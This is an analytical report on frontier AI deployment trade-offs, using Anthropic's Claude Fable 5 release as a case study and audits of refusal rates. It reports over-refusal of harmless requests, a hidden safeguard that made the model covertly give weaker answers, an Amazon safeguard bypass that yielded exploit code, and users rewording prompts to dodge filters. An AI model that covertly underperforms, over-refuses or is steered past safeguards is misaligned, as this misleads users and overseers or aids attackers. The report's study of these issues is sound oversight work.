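# Deployment Trade-offs in Frontier AI: How They Can Be Disclosed and Measured

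## What is decided when a frontier model is deployed?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are well-known families of such models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats frontier models as the top tier of foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can be used in many applications. Deployment means putting a model to use, either inside the company that built it or among customers and the public.

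Most decisions about how a model will be used are still open after it is trained. A company can offer the same model to everyone or to a few vetted organisations, with strict filters or loose ones, fast and cheap or slow and thorough. Many of these choices are deployment trade-offs, in which more of one good, such as protection from misuse, means less of another, such as usefulness. Customers and the public seldom see what else the company considered or what its tests found. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, and list safety practices and testing before release among the areas where information is lacking.

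### The decisions, in the order a developer meets them

A developer can use a new model to write code, run experiments and help design its successor before releasing it to customers. Starting immediately speeds up research, but waiting gives the company time to learn how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that an AI system used heavily inside an AI company might have the opportunity to interfere with the training of later models and with the evidence about their safety. In November 2026, the company announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the wait proves unnecessary, the developer loses research time, but starting too soon can harm people who have no dealings with the company, since Scripps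 News also reports that models have breached other companies during testing.

Next the developer decides whether and when to release the model. An early release brings the benefits to users sooner, while a later one leaves more time for testing and building protections. A developer that waits too long loses sales and perhaps its lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had accepted such losses at many points; *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, agrees that it sometimes has but adds that at other times it hasn't. If a developer releases a model too soon, most of the harm falls on strangers, when somebody uses the model to hurt them. The developer therefore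 has a reason to favour speed. But Anthropic also makes a serious argument against pausing alone. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

Release can mean very different degrees of access. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* separates open access, where anyone can obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), from hosted access, where customers send requests to a model that stays on a provider's computers. It also has categories for research releases and for models that stay inside the company apart from limited outside testing. Wider access lets more people benefit, including academics who want to study a model but could never afford to build one, but it reduces the developer's control. A developer can withdraw a hosted model,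 but once the weights are public it cannot shut down the systems that others build with them, so releasing them by mistake cannot be undone, and the victims of misuse bear the harm. Too narrow a release shuts out people with good uses for the model. Anthropic, for instance, sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted specialists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledges that only a set of US organisations could get the specialist version at the September 2026 launch, which excluded, for example, a hospital's security team in another country.

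After deciding who gets the model, the developer chooses safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from its use, such as trained refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring. Filters usually rely on classifiers, separate models that label requests or answers as allowed or not and can block them or send them to a weaker model. A classifier typically scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the developer sets the score above which it blocks the request. This threshold, called the safeguard's operating point, determines how much harm the safeguard stops and how much harmless use it blocks.

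Developers sometimes deliberately set the operating point so that the system blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company's cybersecurity classifiers block some requests that it knows are likely benign, to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. Over-refusal, the blocking of a harmless request, affects people such as a programmer or nurse with an ordinary question, while harmful compliance, which is giving harmful help that the system should have refused, hurts the attacker's targets.

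An attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless, so that only someone with a record of many requests can detect the attack. The developer must therefore decide how much use to log, how long to keep the logs and who may read them, weighing misuse detection against privacy. With the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic. Those customers bear the risk that someone leaks or misuses their confidential material. Logging too little instead puts the targets of undetected attacks at risk, along with users whose harmless requests the classifiers wrongly block, since Anthropic uses the same records to find such mistakes.

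The last decision is how to balance quality against speed and price. A model that reasons for longer generally gives better answers, but they are slower and more expensive. Developers let customers choose among levels of effort. Claude Opus 5 has five, plus a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The company still picks the default, and users get worse answers if it is too low, or wait longer and use up their allowance if it is too high. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because long waits were making the program appear frozen. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, recounts that users complained the tool had become less intelligent, yet most stayed on medium even after the company added notices about the setting. In April Anthropic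 restored the old default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reported that people on the Pro versions of Cowork, a related product, or of the Claude desktop app could not change the default at the time.

The decisions also trade off against each other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the safeguards improved. Biologists lost access so that everyone else could have the model sooner. This trade-off is visible only when the filter and the release date are considered together.

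### Trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

Suppose a developer has three filters ready for a new model and has tested each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The figures are invented.

| Release option | Protection: harmful requests stopped, out of 100 | Usefulness: harmless requests answered, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 98 | 80 |
| Moderate filter | 90 | 95 |
| Older filter | 85 | 90 |

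The older filter does worse than the moderate one on both protection and usefulness, so the moderate filter dominates it, and nobody who cares only about those two measures has a reason to choose the older one. The strict and moderate filters each beat the other on one measure, so neither dominates the other. These two make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options where a developer cannot do better on one measure without doing worse on another.

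Suppose the model receives 100,000 harmless requests for every 100 harmful ones. Moving from the moderate filter to the strict one stops 8 more harmful requests and blocks 15,000 more harmless ones, or 1,875 harmless requests for each harmful one. A developer that picks the strict filter has judged, knowingly or not, that stopping one more harmful request is worth refusing at least 1,875 harmless ones. That may be right if the harmful requests concern pathogens, and unreasonable if they ask for rude poems. Developers can inform this judgement by measuring how much damage the harmful answers would do, or how many of the blocked users get their answer elsewhere. But no test can determine how many refusals of harmless requests are worth accepting to stop one harmful request, so two people who accept every figure in the table can still disagree about which filter to use.

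The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the same view of trade-offs in AI generally. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to resolve it depends on the values involved. Organisations should resolve it in a transparent and justifiable way.

Better engineering can remove some apparent trade-offs. If the developer in the example built a fourth filter that scored 98 on protection and 95 on usefulness, it would dominate the other three, and the developer would no longer have to choose between the two goals. In real cases, such a fix can take time to arrive. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a system that keeps business customers' data on cloud storage the customers control while still letting the company detect misuse, which would ease the conflict between privacy and monitoring.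 The system was to arrive in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention, which put their privacy ahead of monitoring.

A drop in blocked requests is harder to interpret, because a developer can achieve it either by building a better filter or by loosening the old one. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in the summer of 2026 and reported about 85% fewer biology requests diverted to a weaker model. It gave no matching percentage for harmful and dual-use research requests, saying only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on them. In cybersecurity, it reported around 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because it now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. That part of the drop came from a change in what was allowed, so it is not evidence of a better filter. To distinguish a better filter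 from a looser one, a reader needs the block rates for both harmless and harmful requests, before and after the change.

### What an outsider needs to see

An outsider who wants to judge a deployment trade-off needs five things:

1. The options that the developer considered, including the ones it rejected. Anyone who saw only the moderate and older filters in the table would think the choice obvious.
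2. The measured effect of each option on each of the goods in tension.
3. The uncertainty in those measurements. If every figure in the table could be off by five points, the older filter might be as good as the moderate one.
4. The reason for the choice, which is where the value judgement comes out into the open.
5. Who made the choice, so that others know whom to question and what interests that person had.

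A trade-off is visible to the extent that all five are public. Without the options and the measurements, an outsider can't tell whether a company released a model quickly because it cares little about safety or because its tests found little to worry about. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* argues that a company's conduct reveals how it ranks its priorities, and takes a thinly documented update to OpenAI's GPT-4o as a sign that safety and transparency had slipped below growth. They may have, but a quick release isn't enough to show it.

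Drug regulation offers a precedent for most of the list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes benefit-risk assessments for its decisions on medicines. FDA's *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making* explains that these record the evidence, the uncertainties and the reasoning behind a decision, partly for readers outside the agency. A summary of the guidance from the FDA adds the regulatory options for reducing uncertainty and managing risk. The parallel is imperfect because the FDA assesses other companies' products, while an AI developer is mostly writing about its own. The last item on the list also has support specific to AI, since NIST counts how and when people made deployment decisions, and who made them, as part of transparency about an AI system.

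Anthropic's fairly open explanation of the Claude Code episode meets only part of this test. The company named both options, high and medium effort, and gave its reason. But it described the effect only as "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency", with no figures or margin of error, and did not say who made the decision. The same account shows that a developer can report in good faith that a change did not reduce quality because its tests were too narrow to detect the loss. In April Anthropic also told the model to keep its answers short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction.

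An outsider might look for the five items in three kinds of document that developers publish. A system card, or model card, accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. In a risk report, a developer periodically assesses the overall risk from its models and says whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has committed to one every three to six months. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for identifying and managing the most severe risks, and it can also specify who makes deployment decisions. Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say. But if the case for deployment rests largely on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve the risk report.

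## What did the Claude Fable 5 release show about hidden trade-offs?

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 is a good case for the five-item test, because the company reversed one of its trade-offs within two days and explained the reversal. Later the same week, the US government forced the model offline over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, and much less is public about that decision.

### The release

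In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of a new and more capable class, but gave access only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. One reason was the model's skill at getting past cybersecurity defences, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On 9 June the company released a successor in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 was for the same small group, and Claude Fable 5, which had more safeguards, was for everyone.

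The main text of the launch announcement described three sets of classifiers, which screened for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model. When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic had accepted strict classifiers in order to release the model early, and the strictness could be extreme. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus on the day after launch.

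In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi defended the broad filters, arguing that ordinary customers were never going to get Mythos 5, so without the filters they would have had Opus 4.8 for every request instead of for a few. Anthropic promised not to train models on data kept under the 30-day retention rule and to log every time a staff member looked at it.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page system card, but did not intend users to know when it was active in their conversations. The safeguard covered frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. When it was active, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The original passage, which the blogger Willison (2026) copied out, names three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity while it works, and retraining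 a small part of the model.

Two estimates from that week measure different things. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, while thezvi estimated that all the safeguards together affected roughly 5% of a typical user's queries. Anthropic's launch announcement said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the visible classifiers, but a session can contain many requests. If 100 sessions hold 20 requests each, and five of the sessions each include one switch to Opus, the rate is 5% of sessions but only 0.25% of requests. If thezvi's estimate rests on the session figure, the share of queries affected could be far below 5%.

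The 0.03% figure could obscure a larger effect on some users, since Anthropic expected the effect to fall mostly on fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of it would be affected. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would make the share smaller, but they could still encounter the safeguard routinely in their work.

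### Should a safeguard be invisible?

Anthropic's reasons for the restriction apply whether or not it is visible. The main one, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), is that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, but the developers it least wants to help are also more willing than others to break those terms. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips, a technology in which the US and its allies lead.

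In an apology to developers, which thezvi reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the filter to keep people from probing it. If users see a notice every time the filter fires, a rival can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. The developer then has to make the filter broader, which blocks more harmless use, and test it for longer, which delays the launch. A rival can't easily test rewordings against a hidden filter, so the filter can stay narrow. By this account, Anthropic chose secrecy because it allowed a quick launch with very few false positives. thezvi quotes users who said, perhaps joking, that they were already rewording legitimate research requests to avoid the switch to Opus. People with worse intentions could do the same, and banning accounts does little to stop foreign adversaries.

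When a model's limits are hidden, a user cannot tell a deliberately limited answer from a poor one. An engineer whose training code fails, for example, would not know whether the model had made a mistake or held something back. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics argued a tool should either do what a person asks or make clear that it won't.

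Researchers would have had a worse version of the same problem. Understanding AI reports a worry that the restrictions would prevent academics from benchmarking the model. If a university group had tested how well Fable 5 could do AI research, the safeguard might have lowered the score, and the group would have reported in good faith that the model was weaker at this work than it was. That error would matter because outsiders use such tests to judge how close AI is to speeding up its own development.

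A hidden safeguard can also worry many more people than it affects. thezvi imagines that 3% of queries might come from people who suspect interference, a hundred times the share Anthropic expected to affect. Any odd answer about machine learning becomes suspicious. Anthropic could keep the filter narrow but could not prove this to customers it didn't affect, and placing the disclosure deep in the system card did not help. I find this the most damaging objection, because the supposed advantage of secrecy is that few people notice the safeguard, yet here secrecy makes many people worry about it.

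Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued, in remarks Goldman quotes, that Anthropic was keeping its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same. The frontier would then keep advancing, with more of the power held by one company. Anthropic has said that having the option to slow AI development would be good for the world, but that it would not pause alone, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A visible notice does not address Howard's objection, but it does address one from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepts that Anthropic was within its rights to impose the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, and calls the hidden one the damaging part.

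### Before and after the apology

Anthropic backed down on 10 June. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, repeating a phrase the company had used about Claude Code in April. Requests that triggered the model-development safeguard would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, and businesses that access the model through their own software would receive a refusal with a reason. Anthropic revised the system card the next day.

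The table applies the five-item test to the original passage on the safeguard, as Willison and thezvi quote it, and to what Anthropic published over the next two days.

| What an outsider needs | Original system card, 9 June | After the apology, 10–11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | The hidden limit, with a remark that other safeguards were visible | Both the hidden and the visible version |
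| Measured effects | An estimate of 0.03% of traffic and under 0.1% of organisations; no figure for how much rival work it would stop | A warning of more false positives, with no figure |
| Uncertainty | No range around the estimate | No estimate, so no range |
| Reason for the choice | A reason for the restriction but none for hiding it | Secrecy allowed a faster launch and a narrower filter |
| Who decided | No name | No name |

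The apology made the choice much easier to understand, but the revised section of the card gives less measurement. It drops the 0.03% estimate, which described the hidden filter, and gives no figure for the broader filter that replaced it, saying only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. A changelog at the front records that the safeguard changed, which is good practice, but readers who want to compare the two versions have to find the old estimate in a blog or a news report. thezvi gave the speed of the reversal an A+ and the explanation a B-, partly because Anthropic said too little about how the mistake had happened.

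### The dispute over the flaw

Anthropic received a US export control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed the directive.

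Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's defence rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also argues that all safeguards in the industry have some narrow weakness, so a government that recalled models over such a weakness would stop nearly every new release.

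Outsiders can read Anthropic's argument at length but have to infer the government's from its actions. Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote a letter lifting the controls, but the passages Alberto quotes in *Fable is Back* deal with Anthropic's commitments rather than how dangerous the flaw was.

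There is a plausible case for taking the flaw more seriously than Anthropic did. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release, so releasing Fable 5 to the public was acceptable only because its safeguards worked. An official might therefore care less about the particular vulnerabilities than about what else the same weakness could let through. Anthropic's draft scale for rating such bypasses, published after the model's return, starts instead with how much a bypass adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools. If it adds nothing, it gets the lowest rating and the scoring stops. One of the scale's examples is Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. A bypass that led a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious then but would score zero now, because every scanner detects it.

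Anthropic's account also changed slightly. On 12 June, it mentioned a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In a longer account on 30 June, it also mentioned exploit code, but still called the activity routine defensive work. Yet Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk in its list of uses that Fable 5 should block. Other models could write the same code, so the immediate danger is small, but that doesn't show that the filter worked as intended.

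The wider testing gives Anthropic some support. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. The most useful evidence would come from trying the Amazon technique on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but its account does not describe the attempts behind that conclusion.

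### The return of Fable 5

The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained in close collaboration with the government. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It said the model might still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

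The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how the classifier would handle a different bypass or an attacker who adapts to it. The trade-off was that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, so programmers could see that the change affected them but not by how much.

If Anthropic was right about the flaw, the stricter filter inconvenienced users for very little extra security, since the behaviour was low-risk and available from other models. It did allow Fable 5 to return. Alberto attributes the filter to the government and argues that a company would rather annoy users than defy a government that can shut it down. That fits the order of events, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published the alternatives they discussed, such as a narrower classifier or leaving the old one in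 place.

According to the letter that Alberto quotes, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for future models, and the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. If a later Claude model is delayed or has stricter filters, outsiders may not be able to tell whether Anthropic or the government made that choice.

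## How can a safeguard's protection be weighed against the harmless requests it blocks?

Anthropic reported how often Fable 5's new classifier stopped the Amazon technique, but not how many more harmless requests it flagged. The second number matters as much as the first, because a classifier that blocked every request would also stop every attack. To weigh protection against lost use, a developer has to measure how often the classifier misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones, estimate how many incoming requests are harmful, and decide how bad each kind of error is.

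### The two error rates

Researchers express the errors as conditional probabilities and estimate them on separate sets of test prompts:

- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)
- harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

The vertical bar means "given". If a model refuses 30 of 1,000 harmless prompts, its over-refusal rate is 3%, regardless of how it responds to harmful ones. A model can answer a harmful request safely, for instance by correcting a false claim in it, so its harmful compliance rate can be lower than the share of harmful requests it doesn't refuse.

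Engineers similarly describe a classifier by its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags, and its true-positive rate, the share of harmful requests it catches. These rates describe the classifier alone, but the model also refuses some requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures how many of a system's refusals come from the guardrail rather than the model, and argues that attributing refusals correctly makes published safety numbers smaller. If a classifier catches 95 of 100 attacks but the model would have refused 90 of those 95 anyway, the classifier adds protection against only five.

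### Moving the threshold

Raising a classifier's threshold makes it block fewer harmless requests but let more harmful ones through. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) shows this trade-off in a detector for models that take both pictures and text, where the threshold can be changed without retraining. Most kinds of unsafe request stayed fairly easy to separate from harmless ones across a range of thresholds. One kind was harder to separate, and the choice of threshold mostly depended on how many harmless requests to block in order to catch it.

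Plotting the two rates at every threshold gives a curve, and a developer that publishes one figure for each rate discloses only one point on it. Suppose one company's filter catches 95% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless requests, while a rival's catches 90% and flags 0.1%. The rival may have a better filter and a more lenient policy, since its filter might catch 97% of attacks if it were set to flag 0.5% of harmless requests. If it would catch only 92%, it is the worse filter at that setting. Publishing both curves would let readers compare the filters at the same flag rate and see what each company gave up by choosing its threshold. If the first filter could have caught 94% of attacks while flagging 0.1% of harmless requests, the company is blocking five times as many harmless requests to catch one more percentage point of attacks.

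Some researchers report more than one setting for a safeguard. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard that decides whether an AI agent should carry out an action, ask a person first or refuse, and reports autonomous, balanced and conservative settings for it. The researchers also chose a threshold again using separate data, to check that the first choice didn't just happen to suit the test, and their main conclusions held.

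A classifier's operating point can move even if its threshold stays the same. Some classifiers, known as probes, read the internal activity of the model they protect, so updating the model can shift their scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests this by holding the threshold fixed through an update. It counts a guardrail as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half.

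Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published different rules for choosing the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's early filters against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's filters against cyberattack requests. Its method minimises a weighted total of errors, with the heaviest weight on blocking ordinary harmless requests.

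Both rules contain a value judgement. A limit caps the number of harmless requests the developer will block, however much protection blocking a few more would add. Weights set how much one error matters compared with the other, which gives outsiders a specific number they can dispute.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A hypothetical service receives one million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99 of the malicious ones. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the classifier also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. If the rate is 0.1%, it flags about 1,000 harmless requests, and about 9% of its flags are correct.

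Most flags are wrong here because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by 9,999 to 1. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious, about half the flags from the same classifier, with its 1% false-positive rate, would be right. The developer therefore needs to know roughly how common attacks are before deciding what a flag should trigger. When 99 flags in 100 are wrong, sending a flagged request to a second, more careful check might bother nobody, but closing an account after one flag would be unfair to almost everyone affected.

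Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% while still catching 99% of attacks takes a better classifier. A developer that only raises the threshold on the one it has will miss more attacks. The next table gives three settings of a single classifier and scores them with a simple sum:

total cost = harmless requests blocked × cost of a block + harmful requests missed × cost of a miss

The cost of one blocked harmless request is set at 1.

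| Setting | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 99%, flags 1% of harmless requests | 9,999 | 1 | 10,009 | 10,099 | 19,999 |
| Medium: catches 90%, flags 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| Loose: catches 50%, flags 0.01% | 100 | 50 | 600 | 5,100 | 500,100 |

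With the same classifier in every column, the loose setting does the least total harm when a miss is 10 times as bad as a block, the medium setting when it is 100 times as bad, and the strict setting when it is 10,000 times as bad.

As with the three filters in the first example, an outsider can also use a developer's choice to infer how it weighed missed attacks against blocked harmless requests. Moving from loose to medium blocks 900 more harmless requests and stops 40 more harmful ones, or about 22 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped. Moving from medium to strict blocks about 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. A developer that chooses medium has therefore treated one missed attack as between 22 and 1,000 times as bad as one blocked harmless request.

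The sum is crude because errors of the same kind can do different amounts of harm. Blocking a homework question wastes a minute, but blocking a hospital's security team during an attack can do far more damage. A harmful request that gets through may also do little harm alone, since building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting every answer is about 0.6%. Real attackers can try again, so their chance would be higher, but the example shows why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field.

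### Do models that refuse more also protect better?

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) audits both error rates across 21 models with downloadable weights, using four public benchmarks. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, plus 655 toxic prompts. XSTest combines safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, with unsafe ones that have similar wording. ToxiGen has about 250,000 prompts about demographic groups, roughly half of them toxic, and BOLD has about 7,000 harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Two AI judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each of more than seven million answers as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one.

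The two error rates had a correlation of -0.032 across the models. A correlation of -1 would mean that models which refused more harmless prompts always gave less harmful help, and 0 means no linear relationship. These are five of the models on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
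| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave harmful help on more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Qwen did better than Llama on both measures. A high refusal rate does not guarantee protection, so reporting only one of the two rates leaves out information that the other doesn't provide.

The correlation is weaker evidence than the table because it depends heavily on Airavata. The audit's appendix gives results for 22 models, one more than the number given in the text. Across all 22, the correlation between the OR-Bench figures is about -0.02. Without Airavata it is about -0.38, so among the other models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to give less harmful help. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance.

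Measuring the trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance requires testing one model at several settings, because even a strong correlation across models would not show the trade-off within any one of them. Suppose a weak model's developer can choose between 20% over-refusal with 10% harmful compliance and 10% over-refusal with 20% harmful compliance. A strong model's developer can choose between 4% over-refusal with 2% harmful compliance and 2% over-refusal with 4% harmful compliance. Whatever each developer picks, the weak model is worse on both measures, so comparing the two models suggests that the errors rise together, even though each developer can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

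The audited models are also far from the current frontier. Most have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the earliest dates from 2023. The audit used only English prompts and tested the models without the separate classifiers that companies add to commercial systems.

Newer models also differ on the two rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards and counted how often each model declined to engage. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76.4% and 6.6%. Sonnet 5 therefore declined nearly six times as many benign sequences, with no clear gain on toxins, where the two models' margins of error overlap. But declining a toxin is not necessarily the right response in this test, since screening toxins is legitimate safety work.

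### Unequal groups and disagreeing judges

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. A safeguard can also block requests from the people it is supposed to protect. Llama-3-8B, a related model, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

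The audit also concludes that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Its figures for individual groups support this mainly for Airavata, which gave harmful help on 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the rate was 0.05% for mental disability and 0.59% for Jewish people, the reverse of the claimed pattern. Most of these models protect groups unevenly, but the least protected group varies by model.

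The harm ratings depend on which judge does the rating. The two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but only weakly on harmful compliance (0.356). One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. A tenfold difference could change which filter setting looks best. Most of the disagreements were about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

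A human check did not settle which judge was right. Al Hasan and Biswas report that one of them reviewed 50 cases where the judges disagreed, and sided with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those figures cannot both be right, because a person can agree with at most one of two conflicting labels, so the two counts can total at most 50.

### What a count of refusals misses

Two models can refuse equally often but differ widely in how consistently they treat similar prompts. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a set of about 10,000 prompts by rewording 2,000 originals. They compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, and scored how differently the model processed each pair. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused just under 4.7% of the prompts, but by this measure, 41% of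 Mistral's refusals sharply contradicted its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

The real gap is probably smaller than those percentages suggest. The average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, and the cut-off for a sharp contradiction was 0.75, so a modest difference in scores became a large difference in percentages. The models are also old. Consistency should still be measured separately, because unpredictable refusals frustrate honest users and do little to stop attackers, who can reword their requests.

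More recent models have a similar problem with dual-use requests, which can serve good or bad ends. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 tasks. Each task had a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version, and the ambiguous version was worded in five ways. On average, models answered all five wordings safely for 53% of the tasks and all five unsafely for 21%. For the remaining 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. A benchmark with one wording per task would record many of those tasks as safe or unsafe largely by chance.

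Giving a general answer without instructions may not be a safe compromise between refusing a request and helping with it. Uppaal and colleagues found that such answers to ambiguous requests were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers. A general answer can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. When models first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that in detail, 19% of answers were unsafe. The models chose how to respond, so they may have given general answers to the riskier requests, and the comparison does not prove that generality causes harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and its harm scores on ambiguous requests differed from the average human score by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

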